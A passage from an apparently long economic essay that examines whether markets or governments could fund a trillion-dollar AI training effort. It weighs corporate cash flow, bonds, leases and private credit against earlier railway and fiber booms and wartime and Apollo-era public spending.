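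The $400 billion is an average over good and bad results. If there is a one-in-five chance that the cluster earns nothing, it has to earn $500 billion in the other cases. Delay also raises the amount it must earn. Investors who want 15 percent a year and receive nothing for five years need about $2 trillion back for every $1 trillion they put in.

### Where the money comes from

Companies can spend their operating cash flow, the cash left after day-to-day costs, without borrowing. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that capital spending by the five large technology companies will pass $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020, and exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, reports that spending first exceeded cash flow in the third quarter of 2025, but that comparison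 covers a single quarter.

The shortfall is still small. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and +$18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to the Chinese news report *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Their combined deficit was $26 billion, while they invested more than $210 billion that quarter, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft had a surplus partly because suppliers delivered capacity late. In *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), S&P Global Ratings expects negative free cash flow at all five companies and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

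Bonds have filled much of the gap. Cloud companies and data center developers sold nearly $368 billion of them in the first ten months of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026). This was less than 6 percent of all bonds sold worldwide, but about a third of the increase in worldwide sales. Using a broader definition, EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) estimates AI-related debt issuance at $599 billion and cites a Federal Reserve measure above $680 billion.

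In June 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that the large cloud companies could finance at most $1.4 trillion of capital spending in 2027, or 4.4 percent of US GDP at its 2026 size (龙, *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*). It reached this limit by adding the companies' own cash flow to what the market for investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, could absorb.

New shares suit a venture that will probably fail, because the company never has to repay the money. Anthropic, for example, raised $141 billion from investors. A public company can sell new shares only as far as its owners will let their stake shrink. A firm worth $3 trillion that sold $300 billion of new shares would reduce its existing owners' stake by 9 percent, and by more if the price fell on the news. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent in a day after its third-quarter results, their largest daily fall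 since the company went public. Still, *Financing the AI boom* found that share prices had run far ahead of the pricing of AI firms' debt, so shareholders may be more willing than lenders to fund the riskiest projects.

Leases and joint ventures let a company use a data center it doesn't own. In a March 2026 draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's count of $970 billion in lease commitments by the largest cloud companies, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets. His main example is Hyperion, a campus of about 2 gigawatts that Meta is developing for around $30 billion. Meta sold 80 percent of the equity to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion at 6.58 percent.

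Meta will rent Hyperion under five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. It can leave at each renewal, but if the buildings then sell for less than an agreed minimum, it has to pay the difference. This guarantee makes 20-year lenders willing to accept four-year leases. Accounting rules let Meta leave both the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now, although it will have to pay one or the other. In return, Meta bears an interest rate at least one percentage point above its own borrowing rate, which costs more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. This arrangement works only for tenants whose guarantee lenders trust.

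Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets, is more expensive but more flexible. In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that meeting the big cloud companies' additional computing needs would take $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028. It expected private credit to supply about $800 billion of this, or about $200 billion a year. Part of that money comes from banks. Van Nieuwerburgh gave a preliminary count of $1.4 trillion of debt issued through structures like Hyperion's, with banks holding about half, in an interview reported in 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*. Private credit funds also rely on bank credit lines, so a squeeze on banks would affect them too.

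Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, and pension funds also contribute. *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as saying that it is becoming difficult to track who bears the risks, so the size of these funds' contribution is uncertain. Their own rules on concentration probably limit them more than their size does. A $1 trillion fund that put 5 percent of its money into AI infrastructure would supply $50 billion, so the $1 trillion attempt would need twenty such funds.

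### The $10.3 trillion projection

Van Nieuwerburgh also projects how much money the industry will need, starting from a cost of about $41 billion per gigawatt of power a campus can draw and raising it by 4 percent a year. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) describes his central case, in which developers complete 183 gigawatts of new US capacity by 2032 and 117 later, and never complete another 227.

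The total cost is $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railroads took. If AI raised real economic growth to 4 percent a year, the share would fall only to about 3 percent.

This is an estimate of what the planned capacity would cost, and investors have not yet agreed to pay for most of it. It also covers the whole sector, so it can't be compared directly with the one percent ceiling on a single training run.

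### Spending in 2027 and the revenue to match

Several forecasters expect capital spending to pass $1 trillion in 2027, including Goldman Sachs (September forecast, in البيان's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027*, 2026), Morgan Stanley (in 金融界's *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元*, 2026) and the research firm TrendForce (in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

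| Forecaster | Companies covered | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | $1.2 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies worldwide | $1.2 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | Goldman's five and SpaceX | Above $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | Goldman's five and four Chinese companies | Above $1.5 trillion |

All of these forecasters have a financial interest in the subject. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley earn fees when technology companies sell bonds and shares, borrowers pay S&P to rate their debt, and TrendForce sells research to the electronics industry. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) excludes spending unrelated to AI and puts AI investment within the United States at $581 billion in 2026, or 1.8 percent of GDP, rising to 2.5 percent in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028.

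Estimates of the revenue needed to pay for the spending differ by more than a factor of ten. البيان reports that Goldman thinks the five companies need about $300 billion a year from AI to break even, and that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for returns to be strong. Brown reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that a 10 percent return would require $3.7 trillion a year, or roughly 9 percent of GDP, within six years. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites an estimate by Bain, a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI, that breaking even would take $2 trillion. Bain thought even very fast adoption would bring in only $1.2 trillion.

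Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Goldman's lower figure is for breaking even on five companies' spending, while Van Nieuwerburgh's covers the whole US buildout and includes a 10 percent profit. His figure can be roughly checked with the user cost formula. If the $10.3 trillion is spent evenly over eight years and the assets lose 25 percent of their value a year, they are worth about $4.6 trillion at the end. To cover that yearly loss and a 10 percent return, they must then earn $1.6 trillion a year after running costs. If nothing had lost value by then, they would have to earn $3.6 trillion. So his $3.7 trillion looks high unless running costs are large or the assets last longer than this check assumes.

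Transformative AI could easily earn even $3.7 trillion a year. In the running example, AI takes over work that now costs $30 trillion a year in wages, about eight times the required revenue. If AI could profitably do less than 5 percent of US work, as Acemoglu's inputs implied, that work would be worth under $1.6 trillion a year, and most of the required revenue would have to come from abroad.

### Why funding could stop short

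Lenders don't share in a transformative payoff. Hyperion's lenders will receive 6.58 percent whether AI transforms the economy or earns only enough to cover the rent. In the running example, the $1 trillion attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and is profitable on average for an owner that would keep $6.2 trillion, or 10 percent of the gain, if it succeeds.

Suppose that lenders finance the whole $1 trillion, and that after a failure they can sell the chips and buildings for half of what they cost. At an ordinary interest rate, they would get back an average of only 60 cents on the dollar in present value. To break even, they would need to be repaid $3 trillion if the attempt succeeded, which would in effect make the loan a share in the venture.

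Heavy borrowing also leaves little margin if a project earns less than expected. 许 reports from the interview that when debt finances 90 percent of a project, a 10 percent fall in its cash flow can wipe out the shareholders, and a larger fall starts to cause losses for the lenders.

Lenders to different projects often depend on the same few tenants. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that analysts expect five companies to account for 52 percent of capital spending in the S&P 500 by 2028, up from 13 percent in 2020. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that if demand for AI fell, these companies could move their work from rented data centers into their own. The owners of the rented buildings would then lose tenants at the same time.

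Circular deals, in which AI companies invest in and buy from one another, make the number of independent customers look larger than it is. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid anything. The AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse*, a campaign document, warns that losses could cascade because a handful of buyers make up so much of the market. Circular deals can make sense for a supplier that believes in its customer, but builders and power companies want cash, which ultimately has to come from users or outside investors.

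Higher interest rates have a limited effect on construction. Each extra percentage point adds $10 billion a year to what a $1 trillion cluster must earn, which is small next to its $250 billion in annual depreciation. According to Brown, Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that recent rate rises would not deter much building. The value of a distant payoff is more sensitive to rates. In the running example, raising the discount rate from 10 to 12 percent cuts the gain from $62 trillion to $47 trillion. The buildout may itself raise rates, because it competes for savings with the US government, which borrows about $2 trillion a year.

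The bet may also be too large to spread. An investor who values every doubling of wealth equally (γ = 1 in the welfare formula) should put this much into an all-or-nothing venture:

*best share of wealth = chance of success − chance of failure ÷ profit per dollar if it succeeds*

For the owner with a 10 percent share, this is 0.2 − 0.8 ÷ 5.2, or 4.6 percent. Raising $1 trillion would take investors with combined wealth of about $22 trillion. At γ = 2, the best share of wealth to invest falls to 2.2 percent, and the wealth required rises to $45 trillion. No single company's shareholders have that much, but investors across world markets do.

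Holding other assets protects investors against losses on data centers less than it used to. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that shares of listed data center owners once moved about half a percent for every 1 percent move in the stock market, and now move about 1 percent. They also move more closely with shares of companies unrelated to AI than before. But he notes that owning data center assets could partly insure households against losing their jobs to AI, which might lead some investors to accept a lower return.

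### The record so far

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what companies would spend and investors would fund. Fitzgerald's total for the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose from just over $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. For 2027, the consensus among analysts rose from $920 billion in June to $1.1 trillion by September.

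The bond market has exceeded expectations by even more. Morgan Stanley's 2025 estimate allowed for only about $200 billion of corporate debt over four years, and cloud companies and data center developers sold nearly twice that in ten months of 2026. PREA Quarterly (2026), a real estate investment magazine, reports that an analyst named Arun had worried about how much data center debt would soon fall due. By the summer of 2026 he thought bond sales had eased that problem, although the reliance on a few customers remained. S&P Global finds that the boom has not yet developed the fragile financing of the dot-com years, but sees a risk that companies will switch from cash to debt before their investments earn returns.

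This record is good evidence that markets can finance more than 1 percent of GDP a year for AI as a whole. It is weaker evidence that they would finance a single $1 trillion attempt, because most of the money so far has gone to profitable companies with customers already waiting. Microsoft alone had $677 billion of contracted future revenue in September 2026, up 73 percent in a year.

Investors have also become more selective. After the third-quarter results, they welcomed Microsoft's positive cash flow and sold shares of Alphabet and Meta. Goldman expects spending by the five largest companies to grow 54 percent in 2027 but only 12 percent in 2028, when it would reach $1.4 trillion.

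## Railways and telecom fiber: what earlier private booms returned

Private investors have spent more than 1 percent of a country's GDP a year on one technology before. They did so for years with British railways, American railroads and American telecom networks.

| Boom | Years | Average share of GDP | Same share of US GDP in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1845–1850 | 4.6% | $1.5 trillion a year |
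| US railroads | 1870–1890 | 2.24% | $0.7 trillion a year |
| US telecom and fiber | 1996–2003 | 1.10% | $0.35 trillion a year |

The yearly data behind the British figure come from the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). The American figures, from Van Nieuwerburgh, are rougher. EconoTimes reports that he said the historical shares were compiled on different bases, and that he thought the railroad figure might be too low because it omits locomotives and rolling stock. His March draft had put telecom at 0.8 percent and railroads at 2.4 percent, using a slightly longer period for railroads. So both railway booms clearly passed 1 percent, while the telecom boom passed it in one calculation but not the other.

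Each share covers a whole industry, as the AI sector's yearly budget does.

### The British railway mania

Railway investment in Britain rose from £5 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847, or 7.3 percent of GDP. That was half of all British investment and more than twice what the government spent on the military. Nearly all of the money came from individual shareholders, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. In other countries, including the United States, governments helped finance railways.

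Investors had good reason to like railways in 1845. The lines already open were taking in £3,470 per mile a year, according to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). Promoters' terms for new lines looked cautious by comparison, but their cost and revenue estimates were both wrong.

| Per mile of new line | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £20,000 | £30,000 to £40,000 |
| Yearly revenue | £2,000 | £1,000 to £1,500 |
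| Revenue as a share of cost | 10% | 2.5% to 5% |

If running costs took 40 percent of that revenue, a line in the middle of these ranges earned about 2 percent a year on its cost, less than British government bonds paid.

The three companies that merged into the East Anglian Railway planned to earn a profit of £58,506 a year on £764,400, or 7.7 percent. Their track cost slightly more than twice as much per mile as they had estimated. In 1855, after the railway had been running for years, revenue per mile was still a third below the forecast.

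Existing railways already served the busiest routes, so their revenue was a poor guide to what a new line would earn. Investors confused the average return with the return on additional spending. Established railways made the same mistake when they built branches and bought other lines, and their profits fell sharply.

Odlyzko thinks false bookkeeping hid the railways' poor returns for a while but did not cause them. He also argues that investors had access to trustworthy evidence that demand would fall short, and ignored it until the new lines opened. Popular accounts often blame the poor returns on fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King," who stole from his shareholders.

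In 1845, people were slow to believe the skeptics, partly because they had seen skeptics proved wrong about an earlier railway boom. Railway investment exceeded 1 percent of British GDP every year from 1837 to 1843. Share prices had collapsed at the start of that period, but the lines then did well, and the crash came to look premature. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls the boom a giant, wildly speculative investment episode that nevertheless made money for investors.

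An index of railway shares fell 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë's railway shares, first sold at £50, had once reached £120 but had fallen to £20. Parliament approved 4,538 miles of new railway in 1846 and only 8 miles in 1850.

Railway construction continued for years after the enthusiasm faded. Companies spent £132 million on it from 1846 to 1849, mostly because a half-built line earned nothing. Finishing could make sense even on a bad line. If a mile cost £35,000 to build and would earn £750 a year after running costs, the return on the full cost was 2.1 percent. Once the company had spent half the money, the same £750 was a 4.3 percent return on the remaining half. Companies may therefore spend heavily late in a boom only because stopping would be worse, so their spending is little evidence of whether the original investment was wise.

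The railway mania left Britain with a rail network three times as long. In 1855 the *Economist* called the railways an honor to the age but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures." Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the mania benefited the British economy as a whole.

By a rough calculation, a mile of track had to earn £1,750 a year after running costs to return 5 percent on £35,000, but it actually earned £750. The line was still worth building for the country if passengers and shippers gained at least the missing £1,000 a year beyond what they paid, which is 80 percent of the £1,250 they spent on fares and freight. A new line could easily bring that much benefit to a town that had only coaches and carts, but probably not to one that already had a railway, and some of the new lines duplicated old ones.

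A better plan could have produced the same service for less money, but Odlyzko (2016) doubts that a government of the 1840s would have found one. Few experts understood how demand for railways would develop, so central planning would probably have produced an even less efficient network.

### American railroads

The American boom was less purely private. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* recounts that the federal government gave land and long-term loans to the companies that built the transcontinental railroad. Railroads also sold large amounts of bonds through banks such as Jay Cooke's, which was raising money for a line to the Pacific Northwest. Much of the track ran through thinly settled country, and investors counted on farms and towns to follow it.

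Cooke's bank failed in 1873, before enough of that traffic existed. More than a hundred railroads went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, according to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026). As the title indicates, other investors had become extremely rich from the same boom.

Investors came back after the depression. Van Nieuwerburgh's average of 2.24 percent of GDP covers 1870 to 1890, including the depression, so spending in the better years was higher. *buildout comparisons*, an online collection of historical cases, says the network grew from roughly 53,000 miles in 1870 to nearly 200,000 in 1900. It also gives an estimate that railroads absorbed 10 to 20 percent of GDP in peak years, which is hard to reconcile with Van Nieuwerburgh's figure. Three years at 15 percent would account for nearly all the spending that his average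 implies for the full 21 years.

Bankruptcy usually wiped out a railroad's shareholders and cut what its bondholders received, but the trains kept running. Farmers far from rivers and canals could send grain to distant markets no matter who owned the track. Land grants and subsidized loans also moved some of the risk from investors to taxpayers, so a private return that leaves out this government aid overstates how well the investment performed.

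### The fiber boom and a false growth rate

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily and sold shares to lay fiber-optic cable. Listed American carriers increased their yearly capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold a year.

Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* describes an industry report that traced the claim to a 1997 press release from the carrier WorldCom and a 1998 report by the US Department of Commerce. The department took its numbers from another company's paper, which had relied partly on WorldCom data, so the two sources were not fully independent. More than a dozen companies built expensive networks because of the claim, according to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*.

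Traffic had grown that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but after that it roughly doubled each year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed this during the boom, and also used simple arithmetic to rule the claim out. If traffic had grown 16-fold a year from the end of 1994, it would have multiplied almost 17 million times by the end of 2000. Each of 500 million users would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock, when most had modems that managed 28,000 at best and used them for less than an hour a day. Yet in late 2000 the head of Level 3, a large fiber company, was still citing the claim to financial analysts as proof that supply could not keep up.

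Carriers also mistakenly applied the internet's growth rate to their whole network, although the internet used only a tenth of long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* gives the shares and growth rates in the first columns of this table, and the last column applies them to the next four years.

| Traffic | Share of bandwidth, 1997 | Yearly growth | Demand in 2001 (all traffic in 1997 = 1) |
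|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Private corporate networks | 45% | 40% | 1.7 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 1.6 |
| Total | 100% | | 4.0 |

Total demand therefore grew about fourfold. Had the internet really grown 16-fold a year, demand would have grown more than 6,500-fold, and nobody could have built enough fiber. The investment made sense to anyone who believed the 16-fold figure, but that figure implied more than 1,600 times the demand that materialized.

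Over the same four years, long-distance capacity grew about 500-fold. Companies laid five times as many miles of fiber, and engineers learned to send about a hundred times as much data through each strand by using many colors of light at once. By one estimate, carriers used only 2.7 percent of the fiber in 2002.

Some executives expected cheap capacity to create demand. The Swiss academic network SWITCH provides a small test. In December 1998 it tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States, and traffic rose briefly, then returned to its usual trend. From 1996 to early 2001, capacity on the link grew 165 percent a year, while traffic grew 88 percent.

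Global Crossing, which had laid cables around the world, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom, which had hidden billions of dollars of costs, followed in July. With $107 billion of assets, it was the largest American bankruptcy up to that time. But customers hadn't left, and Odlyzko found that total revenue from telecom services was still rising. Odlyzko placed the real crash among equipment suppliers.

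One transatlantic cable shows how customers can benefit from investors' losses. The Canadian company 360networks spent $850 million on the cable, which later sold for $18 million, about 2 percent of that amount. Running it cost $10 million a year. To earn 10 percent a year on the construction cost, the first owner needed $95 million a year from customers. The second owner needed less than $12 million to earn the same rate on its purchase price, so it could cut prices by almost 90 percent.

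### When investors lose and the public gains

These cases show that private investors can raise more than 1 percent of GDP a year for a technology they believe in. But their willingness to spend that much does not show that the payoff will justify the money. Investors in British railways did well in the 1830s and badly in the 1840s, when they spent far more.

When builders go bankrupt, others can still use the assets they leave behind. *buildout comparisons* describes a second wave of operators who bought assets for about ten cents on the dollar. The low resale price shifts the loss to the original owner but does not eliminate it. If a network costs $100 to build and earns $2 a year, a buyer who pays $10 for it earns 20 percent, but the return on the resources used to build it is still 2 percent. The network was worth building only if customers gained enough beyond the prices they paid.

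A large total gain to the public doesn't mean that the last part of the spending was worthwhile. Britain could have had most of the benefit of its railways for less than 7 percent of GDP a year. Likewise, the first fiber between two cities was worth far more than the tenth.

An AI owner who captures 5 percent of the value AI creates is in the position of a railway shareholder in 1845, but cannot charge every user the way a railway could charge every passenger.

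### Many lines or one attempt

A railway boom consisted of separate investments, so a finished line could earn fares even if a line in the next county never opened. Parliament approved about 9,400 miles between 1844 and 1847, but British companies had added only about 4,650 miles to the network by 1851. Many projects failed before much money had been spent on them.

The return on the $1 trillion attempt in the running example depends almost entirely on one result, although the owner could still earn something from the chips if the attempt failed.

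The largest single railways were nevertheless big enough to be relevant to the one percent ceiling. The London and Birmingham Railway, 112 miles long, cost about £5 million in the 1830s, or 1 percent of a year's GDP, and private investors paid for all of it over five years. That makes it a closer precedent for the ceiling than any whole-industry total. However, it was only a third as large, relative to the economy, as the $1 trillion attempt, and it used a technology that was already known to work.

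### How long the assets last

Railway track and fiber can stay useful long enough for demand to catch up with capacity. Between 1997 and the end of 2001, the ratio of fiber capacity to demand rose about 125-fold. If demand had then doubled every year, it would have taken seven years to catch up. The fiber would still have worked by then, but AI chips, which stay useful for about four years, would not have lasted that long.

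The next table compares an asset that lasts 25 years with one that lasts four. It assumes that each would otherwise earn the same income every year, that both age whether or not anyone uses them, and that the discount rate is 10 percent. The figures are illustrative.

| Years without customers | Value lost, 25-year asset | Value lost, 4-year asset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29% |
| 2 | 19% | 55% |
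| 3 | 27% | 78% |
| 7 | 54% | 100% |

An AI developer that builds two years too early loses more than half the value of its chips, about the same share that a cable owner loses by building seven years too early.

The difference in durability is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The buildings and power equipment of an AI campus outlast several generations of chips. If Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion buildout went ahead and demand then disappeared, about a third of the money, or $3.4 trillion, would have gone into assets usable for decades. Fiber also became commercially outdated faster than it wore out. In 2001 carriers still sold undersea capacity on 25-year contracts, and Odlyzko pointed out that a customer whose traffic doubled every year would outgrow such a contract in about three years.

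Gluts of short-lived assets also end sooner. If firms stopped buying chips that last four years, and the ages of their existing chips were evenly spread, a quarter of the original stock would retire each year and prices could recover before long. The telecom glut lasted longer because fiber is more durable. A shorter glut helps the firms that survive a bust, but it leaves the public with less cheap capacity than the telecom bust did.

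### Demand in 2026 and idle fiber in 2001

The strongest reason to think AI differs from earlier booms is that customers are already paying for it. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure equals 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. Buyers such as Anthropic have been paying extra for short-term capacity, whereas most fiber in 2001 had no customers.

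The figures for AI demand are also more reliable than those for telecom demand were in the 1990s. Carriers then rarely published their traffic, so a false growth rate could circulate for years. AI companies report their sales, and Anthropic discloses both its revenue and its commitments in its prospectus. Investors can still wrongly assume that recent growth will continue, but they are less likely to misjudge how fast sales have grown so far.

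Strong demand today shows that existing capacity is needed, but it is weaker evidence that capacity opening in two or three years will be. SWITCH's link was extremely congested in 1998, three years before the glut. British railways earned more per mile in 1845 than in any of the next six years, and by 1850 revenue per mile had fallen by 40 percent. In both cases, demand for existing capacity was strong when companies decided to build much more.

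Efficiency gains contributed heavily to the telecom bust, and they could do the same in AI. Most of the 500-fold growth in telecom capacity came from sending more data through each fiber rather than from laying more fiber. If algorithms improve threefold a year, each AI chip can do 81 times as much of a given kind of work after four years. Telecom demand didn't rise to match a gain of that size. AI demand has so far, because customers have moved on to longer and harder tasks as old ones got cheaper, and chips have stayed scarce. Spending at the present rate is a bet that customers will keep doing this.

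Warren and Gildea present a discouraging historical record. In a study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries, Gildea found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout, and three in four of them ended in a bust. Share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. In the AI boom, as in those that went bust, investors can buy shares in companies devoted solely to the new technology, and outsiders supply much of the money, often as debt. Rivalry between firms may also be inflating the AI boom, as *The AI investment race* argues.

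The three-in-four figure is better evidence about share prices than about payoffs. A boom counts as a bust if prices collapse, even if the technology later earns back its cost, as British railways did after the crash of the 1830s. None of these technologies could have replaced most human labor. British railways took in £26 million a year by 1860, about 3.5 percent of GDP, so even a company that owned every line could not have earned a transformative return. AI might earn one, but the investors who paid for the first wave could still lose their money before it does.

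Revenue growth over the next two years will show how well the comparison holds. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue has to grow 64 percent a year to cover the data centers that companies have committed to open in that time. AI companies' revenue has recently been roughly tripling each year, so growth could slow a great deal and still be enough. If growth fell below the required rate, firms could cancel undelivered chips, which would be easier than abandoning a half-dug tunnel was for Victorian railway directors.

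## What governments have spent and could appropriate

British railways and American cable companies depended on investors, who eventually stopped investing. A government can tax and borrow instead, and it values security as well as financial returns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the history of public spending to argue that spending far more than 1 percent of GDP is feasible.

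In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that AI investment could reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3 percent of US GDP, and that a single training cluster might cost that much by 2030. He expected companies to pay for most of this as long as AI revenue kept growing, but thought national security could motivate a government project if revenue fell short. $1 trillion a year looks modest next to wartime borrowing, which he used as a comparison. Britain, France and Germany each borrowed more than a year's GDP during the First World War, and the United States borrowed more than 60 percent of GDP during the Second, equivalent to over $17 trillion when he wrote.

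A later chapter, *IV. The Project*, predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a US government-led effort, and that Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

His forecast about Congress has not yet been tested, but his forecast of private spending has held up well. He guessed that the world would invest about $500 billion in AI around 2026. Five American companies alone are now forecast to spend $755 billion, though not all of it on AI.

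### Peak years compared

Cotra's figures for the Manhattan and Apollo projects, 1.7 and 3.6 percent, are each program's total cost divided by one year's GDP. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) instead puts each program's spending in its peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP.

By the same account, NASA received $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966, $3.0 billion of it for Apollo. The agency's total was about 0.6 percent of GDP. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, puts NASA's peak at 0.8 percent.

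*Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (Daggett 2010) separates total defense spending from the added cost of the fighting. The added cost is the fairer comparison, because an AI program would also come on top of existing spending. Daggett had to estimate the added cost differently for different wars, so the figures are approximate. The last column of the table applies each share to US GDP in 2026.

| Program or war | Peak year | Share of GDP | Same share in 2026 |
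|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1946 | 0.4% | $126 billion |
| Apollo program | 1966 | 0.4% | $126 billion |
| NASA as a whole | 1966 | 0.6–0.8% | $190–250 billion |
| Vietnam War, added cost | 1968 | 2.3% | $720 billion |
| Korean War, added cost | 1952 | 4.2% | $1.3 trillion |
| Second World War, added cost | 1945 | 35.8% | $11.3 trillion |

US defense spending in the Second World War peaked at around 40 percent of GDP. It was 37.9 percent in 1944 according to budget records, while the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) reports more than 40 percent in both 1943 and 1944, using a measure that includes payments to veterans.

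As a share of GDP, $1 trillion a year is eight times the peak spending on the Manhattan Project or Apollo and falls between the added costs of the Vietnam and Korean wars. It is small only compared with spending in a world war. The running example's outlay is $1 trillion in total, which over five years would take 0.6 percent of GDP a year, about as much as NASA did at its height.

The best peacetime precedent is federal research and development as a whole, which reached almost 2 percent of GDP in 1964, according to the Congressional Budget Office. *Maintaining the US Lead in Science and Technology*, from the Conference Board, puts it at roughly $200 billion a year more recently, or about 0.6 percent of GDP. An extra 1 percent of GDP for AI would bring the total to 1.6 percent, still below the 1964 peak. But the 1964 money paid for missiles, rockets, medicine and much else, and no single program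 received half of it.

### How the United States paid for the Second World War

Congressional Research Service's *Financing Issues and Economic Effects of American Wars* gives yearly figures that show where the money came from.

| Share of GDP | 1940 | 1944 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 1.7% | 37.9% | +36.2 points |
| Tax revenue | 6.8% | 20.9% | +14.1 points |
| Other spending, without interest | 7.2% | 4.7% | −2.5 points |
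| Deficit | 3.0% | 22.8% | +19.8 points |

Taxes covered about two-fifths of the increase. Congress extended the income tax to most of the population, had employers withhold it from wages, and raised the tax on excess profits to 90 percent. Borrowing covered more than half. Citizens bought small war bonds, which supplied about a quarter of the borrowed money. The Federal Reserve created money to buy government debt and hold interest rates down.

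So much new money would normally have driven up prices. The government fixed prices, rationed consumer goods, and kept the value of goods for sale below people's incomes so that they had to save. It also told factories what to make and steered credit to firms that produced war materials.

The economy also had slack in 1940, when unemployment was 14.6 percent. By official figures, real output grew 75 percent over the next four years. Output excluding military spending was about a tenth larger in 1944 than in 1940, although price controls make wartime output hard to measure. The United States has far fewer idle workers in 2026. In February, CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projected unemployment of 4.6 percent for the year. A large AI program would have to take electricians, turbines and chips away from other uses, which would push up their prices.

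The government also has less room to borrow. Federal debt held by the public was 108.6 percent of GDP in 1946, after the war. CBO projected that it would reach 100.6 percent in 2026, before any mobilization.

A program of 1 to 3 percent of GDP wouldn't need most of these wartime measures. President Truman largely paid for the Korean buildup with higher taxes and cuts in other spending, though he also relied on price controls. The wars leave little doubt that the United States could raise $1 trillion a year if its voters and Congress wanted to, but they are much weaker evidence that a forecast about AI could persuade voters and Congress to do it.

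### Consent before and after an attack

The atomic bomb also began as a contested forecast. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about it in 1939, and the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money. According to Aschenbrenner, American officials ignored a March 1941 British finding that a bomb was achievable. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Aschenbrenner attributes the officials' change of mind mainly to growing agreement among scientists. That agreement surely mattered, but the attack meant the money could come from a war budget the public already supported.

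Most of Congress never knowingly approved the Manhattan Project. Early in 1944 its leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check," without knowing what it was for. The project had been estimated to cost $148 million and ended up costing $2.2 billion. Secrecy was possible partly because the project took only 1 percent of federal spending in its peak year. An AI program costing 1 percent of GDP today would take about 4 percent of federal spending, and its data centers would use gigawatts of power and be impossible to hide.

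The public consented to Apollo only after two Soviet successes. The first, the Sputnik satellite, led to the creation of NASA. Congress didn't fund the moon program until 1961, after the Soviet Union had put a man into space.

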